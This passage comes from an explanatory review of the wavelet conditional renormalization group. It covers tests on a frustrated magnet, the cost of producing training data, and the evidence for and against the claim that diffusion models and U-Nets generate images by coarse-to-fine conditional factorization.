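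Jung and Ozawa found similar signals in two systems out of equilibrium. In Active Model B+, the total entropy is almost symmetric as the average density changes, but the coarse-scale entropies differ between connected domains and isolated bubbles. In a model of opinion dynamics, where people on a grid repeatedly average their opinions with those of like-minded neighbours, the coarse-scale entropies peak at both edges of the regime that favours consensus.

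They also greatly reduced the computation needed for learning by ignoring quadratic couplings beyond two or three sites. Learning a model of 128 × 128 fields now takes less than a day on one processor, whereas the 2022 code took several weeks on 40 processors for 64 × 64 fields.

### A frustrated magnet

The φ⁴ model is a convenient test, but physicists already have fast cluster algorithms for its close relative, the Ising model. In August 2026 Bandini and colleagues chose a magnet for which those algorithms fail. Its neighbouring sites favour the same sign, while sites two steps apart along a row or column favour opposite signs. No arrangement satisfies every pair, which physicists call frustration. The known rules for building clusters fail even when the frustration is weak.

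The magnet can be uniform, disordered or patterned, depending on the temperature and the strength of the competing interaction. Bandini and colleagues used ordinary Monte Carlo to produce 3,000 fields of 64 × 64 sites for a representative point in each of its five phases and for one point at a phase transition. They fitted the conditional energies by score matching, with Haar wavelets for the uniform textures and Daubechies wavelets for the patterned ones. The generated fields generally matched the originals in their histogram of site values and their structure factor, which measures how strongly each wavelength is present.

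Bandini and colleagues found that the decorrelation time of local Monte Carlo at the transition grows with system size L as a power law with exponent 2.11 ± 0.04. This is compatible with the established exponent of about 2.17 for the two-dimensional Ising model; their introduction gives about 2.16. With L = 64, the slowest quantity took around 10,000 sweeps to decorrelate, while the wavelet details needed only a small, roughly constant number at every scale and system size tested. Both procedures were compared using the average squared field value, so the comparison is more direct than the 2022 timing test, which had to use different quantities.

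Since a grid of side L has log₂L layers of detail, they conclude that the number of sweeps per new field grows as log₂L. The 2022 paper claimed a constant time, which is also right if time is measured as work per site. Coarse layers hold so few values that one sweep through every layer takes only about as much work as one sweep over the full grid, so doubling L adds a layer but hardly changes the work per site. The logarithm therefore matters mainly on hardware that can update a whole layer in parallel, where the number of successive sweeps determines the waiting time.

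The gain in speed comes with a loss of accuracy. At the transition, the distribution of the energy per site in the generated fields was visibly off. The distribution of magnetization was right, but this is an easy test because WCRG learns the magnetization directly as the coarsest value, and adding wavelet details can't change it. Bandini and colleagues trace the energy error to the formula for the conditional energies, which has only a quadratic term and a local potential and so leaves out most of the kinds of interaction that coarse-graining generates. More training data wouldn't remove this error. Fixing it would require a richer formula, which they leave to future work.

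The method also had trouble with the antiphase, a rigid checkerboard whose squares are two sites wide. Coarse-graining averages this pattern away, so the coarse fields contain little information about it, and the finest layers have to produce it across the entire grid almost entirely without that information. WCRG works best when large-scale order is visible in the coarse fields.

### Where the training fields come from

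All of these studies used example fields from simulations for training. Near a phase transition, generating these fields can take a lot of computation. Bandini and colleagues kept only fields separated by at least twice the longest decorrelation time, so at the transition they needed up to 60 million sweeps to produce their 3,000 training fields.

For equilibrium models, then, WCRG saves time only on the fields generated after training. These extra fields are of limited use because the couplings contain the sampling error of the training set. Generating a million fields from a model trained on 3,000 estimates the model's averages very precisely but doesn't correct any errors in them.

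If larger grids need more training fields for the same accuracy, the total computing time will also grow faster than expected from the sampling times. Bandini and colleagues expect this effect to be weak but haven't measured it.

The effort of producing examples matters less for active matter or lensing, where researchers have no known energy to sample from and must simulate the dynamics or collect observations in any case. WCRG gives them an explicit energy and an entropy that the simulation alone would not provide.

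## The claim that deep generative networks do the same thing

At the end of their 2022 paper on WCRG, Marchand and colleagues write that their work "suggests" that many deep networks may be computing a conditional renormalization group. Such networks can learn to generate convincing faces from about 100,000 examples, despite the curse of dimensionality. If they factorize images scale by scale, as WCRG does with magnets, that would help explain how they do this.

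### The correspondence, part by part

The resemblance is closest for the U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry detail between stages of the same size. Its layers are mostly convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights across the image.

| WCRG | Deep network |
|---|---|
| A wavelet filter slides over the field and keeps every second value | Convolution and subsampling |
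| "Hat" functions built from max(x, 0) make up the local potential | Rectifiers, which replace negative values with zero |
| A scale factor normalizes the variance of the detail | Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values by their mean and variance over a batch of examples |
| Gradient descent fits the coupling parameters | Stochastic gradient descent fits the weights |
| Sampling goes from coarse fields to fine ones | The second half of a U-Net goes from small images to large ones |
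| Metropolis finds the detail by random trial and error | Deterministic layers compute their output directly |

Marchand and colleagues point out the difference in the last row. Metropolis is slow but guarantees the optimal solution, and they think suitable deterministic proposals could replace its random ones and close the gap.

Most of this table would also fit a network that only classifies images. WCRG also differs from a deep network in that its filters are fixed in advance, whereas the network learns its own and applies rectifiers many times in succession. The comparison makes it plausible that a U-Net could carry out something like a conditional renormalization group, but the 2022 paper doesn't test whether any trained network does.

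Mallat put the idea more broadly in *Physics and Machine Learning*, an interview with Foffano that followed his 2024 Salam lectures at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics. He said the architecture of machine-learning systems shows the same progressive aggregation of variables as the renormalization group. In 2025 he told CNRS News that image-recognition networks begin by computing a wavelet transform and then build a hierarchy in which, for example, the eyes are placed relative to the face and the pupils relative to the eyes. But he added that the deeper layers respond to much more specialized structures, such as a particular melody or face, and that their properties "remain poorly understood".

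### An earlier dispute

Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab had made a stronger claim in 2014, that one form of the renormalization group maps exactly onto deep learning. Their networks were stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines, in which an energy function couples a layer of visible units to a layer of hidden ones. Kadanoff's variational renormalization group couples fine variables to coarse ones in a similar way, and Mehta and Schwab showed how to translate one set of formulas into the other. After they trained a stack on Ising fields near the phase transition, its hidden units responded to compact blocks of sites, much like Kadanoff's averages.

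Henry Lin and Max Tegmark, later joined by David Rolnick, objected that a physicist who renormalizes has already decided to keep the large-scale behaviour, so the procedure is closer to supervised learning, where someone specifies the right answers, than to learning from raw examples. They also offered a counterexample. Schwab and Mehta replied that the objection rested on a misreading of Kadanoff's procedure and that the counterexample was compatible with their mapping.

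WCRG avoids part of this dispute because its wavelet defines in advance what counts as coarse. The hypothesis behind it, that the detail has a simple probability distribution given the coarse field, is also more testable.

### Three claims to keep apart

The 2022 conjecture is that ordinary generative networks succeed because they exploit a multiscale conditional structure in images. Even if that is false, images may have this structure, and building it into a generator may improve the results or reduce the computation needed.

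Most of the evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. To train one, researchers add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to clean images and teach a network to undo it. The best possible denoiser turns a noisy image y into the average of all the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by their probability. This average equals

y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y),

where p_σ is the distribution of noisy images. The gradient, called the score, is minus the slope of the noisy images' energy. So a network that denoises well has learned the slopes of an energy function without computing Z. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and follows the score through many small steps as the noise level falls.

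### Whether images have the structure

Faces have long-range order, since the two eyes match and the chin sits below the mouth. In *Learning Multi-Scale Local Conditional Probability Models of Images* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues tested whether a network needs input from distant parts of the image to reproduce that order once it has the coarse image.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues split 160 × 160 faces into a 40 × 40 coarse image and two levels of Haar wavelet detail. One network denoised the whole coarse image. Others denoised the detail given the coarser image, and each of their output values depended only on a small window of the input. Kadkhodaie and colleagues proved that a network restricted in this way can compute the conditional score exactly if and only if no detail value depends directly on anything outside its window. Shrinking the windows therefore tests how local the dependencies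 in the images are, as well as the ability of the network.

The wavelet networks did nearly as well with 9 × 9 windows as with much larger ones, although 9 × 9 windows cover only about 1 per cent of the layer at the finest scale. With 5 × 5 windows, they lost accuracy only when the noise was light. Networks that worked directly on pixels got much worse as their windows shrank. Under heavy noise, even a pixel network with 43 × 43 windows did worse than a wavelet network with 5 × 5 windows.

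This is good evidence that the fine detail of a face is local given the coarse image. However, the factorization stopped at 40 × 40, and the network for that coarse image, which determines much of what makes the picture a face, used all 1,600 pixels at once. A 9 × 9 window also contains 324 numbers, counting the coarse image and the three orientations of detail. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge that this is too many to explain how the network learns from a realistic amount of data. Their faces were cropped and centred, and they expect more varied photographs to need a much larger network for the coarse image.

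### Whether building it in helps

Guth, De Bortoli and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Score-Based Generative Modeling*, replaced WCRG's Metropolis sampling with diffusion. Their model generates a small image, then runs a separate diffusion for each layer of normalized wavelet detail.

For Gaussian fields, they proved that standard diffusion reaches an error ε per pixel in at most

C κ³ / ε²

steps, where C is a constant and κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. For photographs κ grows roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so doubling the width multiplies this upper bound by eight. Normalized wavelet layers keep κ bounded, as in WCRG, so the limit becomes C/ε² steps at every size. Experiments on φ⁴ fields at the transition showed the same contrast, with an error that depended strongly on the grid size for standard diffusion and hardly at all for the wavelet version.

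They then generated 128 × 128 celebrity portraits, starting from 32 × 32 images. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a recognition network finds in generated and real images; lower is better. The wavelet model's FID levelled off after at least a hundred times fewer steps than standard diffusion's. But it levelled off at about 20, while standard diffusion can get below 10 with thousands of unevenly spaced steps. Guth and colleagues attribute this to the 32 × 32 stage, where long waves still have far more variance than short ones.

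Both models used U-Nets, so a U-Net evidently wasn't enough to give the standard model WCRG's fast sampling. The benefit came from changing the sampling procedure around the network.

Masuki and Ashida (2025), in *Generative diffusion model with inverse renormalization group flows*, built the renormalization group into the noise. They replace a wave of wavenumber k and amplitude φ(k) with

√K φ(k) + noise of variance (1 − K)/k².

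K is a cutoff function that is near 1 for waves much longer than a chosen length scale and near 0 for much shorter ones. The length scale increases as the image is corrupted, so short waves disappear first. With the same U-Net, this model had a better FID than standard diffusion on small photographs and faces, and it matched the quality of a thousand standard steps in a few hundred. It also predicted the structures of 182 proteins better than standard diffusion did with the same network and number of steps, although DeepMind's AlphaFold2 was more accurate.

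It is less clear that the coarse-to-fine order produced these gains. For images, Masuki and Ashida's choice of cutoff amounts to K = Λ²/(Λ² + k²), where Λ is the wavenumber at which the cutoff takes effect. Dividing each wave by √K gives the clean image plus white noise of variance 1/Λ². Standard diffusion also uses white noise, apart from an overall scaling, and this noise hides short waves first because they are the weakest in natural images. The two models therefore destroy and rebuild detail in the same order. They differ in the spacing of the noise levels, how strongly each wave enters the network, and the removal of waves above Λ.

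Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, tested the order directly. They gave the noise the same spectrum as the data, so that all wavelengths disappear at the same rate and return together. They tried two noise schedules for each method, and these are the better FIDs after 1,000 steps:

| Images | Standard noise | Equal noise at all wavelengths |
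|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 32 × 32) | 13.85 | 13.63 |
| CelebA (faces, 64 × 64) | 6.59 | 8.56 |
| LSUN Church (churches, 128 × 128) | 20.09 | 19.80 |

Falck and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform about equally well, though standard noise is clearly better on faces. Equal noise reproduced fine texture better. A simple classifier given only the shortest waves distinguished standard samples from real images 62 to 65 per cent of the time, but did little better than chance on the equal-noise samples.

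Equal noise also did much better on churches with only 50 steps, reaching an FID of 19.42 against 29.36 for the better standard schedule. Matching the noise to the data's variance is a kind of normalization, which WCRG does layer by layer. So normalization may account for much of the speed even without a coarse-to-fine order. The experiment doesn't show what happens inside the network, because Falck and colleagues deliberately kept a U-Net working on pixels.

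The order seems to matter more when the network processes only a small window of the image at a time. Masuki and Ashida (2026), in *Renormalization Group Flow Matching for Scalable Local Generative Modeling*, studied this case with flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a velocity field carrying noise to data. Their procedure turns the shortest waves into Gaussian noise, discards them and moves the remaining waves to a coarser grid, so the same window covers a larger part of the image. To generate an image, they reverse the process and draw new values for the discarded waves from their known Gaussian distribution.

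They proved that the velocity at a point can be computed from a neighbourhood of width proportional to

(1/Λ) [ln L + ln(1/ε)],

where L is the width of the system and ε is now the allowed error in the generated distribution. Moving to coarser grids absorbs the factor 1/Λ, so the window needs to grow only logarithmically with L. The proof assumes that interactions stay nearly local as coarse-graining proceeds. It allows long-range dependence only if hidden variables shared across the system account for it.

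On a one-dimensional Ising model, the method reproduced correlations over distances much longer than its window, where ordinary flow matching with the same restriction failed. It also generated more coherent faces, but at 256 × 256 pixels distant parts of a face didn't always match. Masuki and Ashida suggest adding a global description of the image to fix this. These comparisons show that the renormalization group helps local generators, but not that it helps a large network that already sees the whole image.

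### What ordinary trained networks do

A diffusion model that learned the exact score for a finite training set couldn't make new images, because every sample would end at one of the training images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) argues that convolutional networks make new images because they can't learn this exact score. In these networks, each output pixel depends only on a nearby window, and the same rule applies everywhere in the image.

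Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser under these two restrictions. It compares the window around each pixel with windows from anywhere in the training images, then pulls the pixel towards the centres of those that match best. The result is a mosaic of training patches. The formula needs no training, only a choice of window size at each noise level. Given the same starting noise as a trained network, it predicted that network's image with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best architecture on each of four datasets. (An r² of 1 would be a perfect prediction.)

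This is unusually strong evidence because the theory predicts individual images. Like WCRG, it is local and uses the same rule everywhere, and the networks it describes also generate coarse structure before fine structure. But it contains no wavelets and no separate probability for the detail given a coarser image. It also works well only for small convolutional networks. For U-Nets with attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another directly, the median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.77.

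Mallat and Guth also co-wrote a paper with Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli that offers a different explanation, *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They trained pairs of U-Nets on separate sets of faces, then generated images with each pair from the same noise. With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced its own examples, but with 100,000, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that resembled none of their training images. The networks had learned almost the same distribution from different data, so their architecture and training must favour solutions that suit faces.

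To find out what they favour, Kadkhodaie and colleagues wrote the denoiser as

f(y) = Σ λₖ(y) ⟨y, eₖ(y)⟩ eₖ(y).

The eₖ are patterns, ⟨y, eₖ⟩ measures how strongly each one is present in the noisy image, and λₖ sets how much of it to keep. In a wavelet transform the patterns are the same for every image. In the trained networks they changed with the image, forming waves that followed its contours and filled its smooth regions. For artificial images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries, mathematicians already knew that patterns of this kind are nearly optimal, and the networks came close to the best possible denoising. The networks also used such waves on other images where these patterns were a poor choice, which suggests that the tendency comes from the network rather than the data.

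This explanation doesn't rule out the WCRG conjecture, since adaptive waves could help a network compute how fine detail depends on coarse structure. But it attributes the success to patterns that adapt to each image, and it doesn't need a factorization across scales. None of these studies tests the conjecture directly, which would require recovering the conditional probabilities from an ordinary U-Net and showing that its performance depends on them.

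*On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further evidence for harmonic patterns in convolutional U-Nets, but transformers don't appear to produce them. Diffusion transformers cut an image into patches and process them with attention, instead of repeatedly shrinking and enlarging the image as a U-Net does. So an explanation based on the parts of a U-Net doesn't automatically apply to them.

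### Beyond images and physical fields

Falck and colleagues show that long waves also have much more variance than short ones in video, audio and maps of protein density. Masuki and Ashida found a similar pattern along protein chains, which is why they could treat a protein as a one-dimensional field. These results make normalization by scale reasonable to try on such data. They are weaker evidence for the conditional structure, because a spectrum doesn't show whether fine detail depends only on its surroundings once the coarse version is known. Kadkhodaie and colleagues used their window test to check this on faces.

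The case for text is even weaker. Falck and colleagues mention a parallel between diffusion and language models, since both generate new parts given what they have already produced. But a language model usually adds one word at a time, while WCRG starts with a coarse version of the whole field. Averaging neighbouring pixels gives a smaller picture, but there is no equally obvious way to average words into a shorter text. Mirafzali and Marinescu (*Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, 2026) note that researchers increasingly use flow and diffusion models for language. That alone doesn't show that language has the structure WCRG needs, and none of the experiments above tests for that structure in text.
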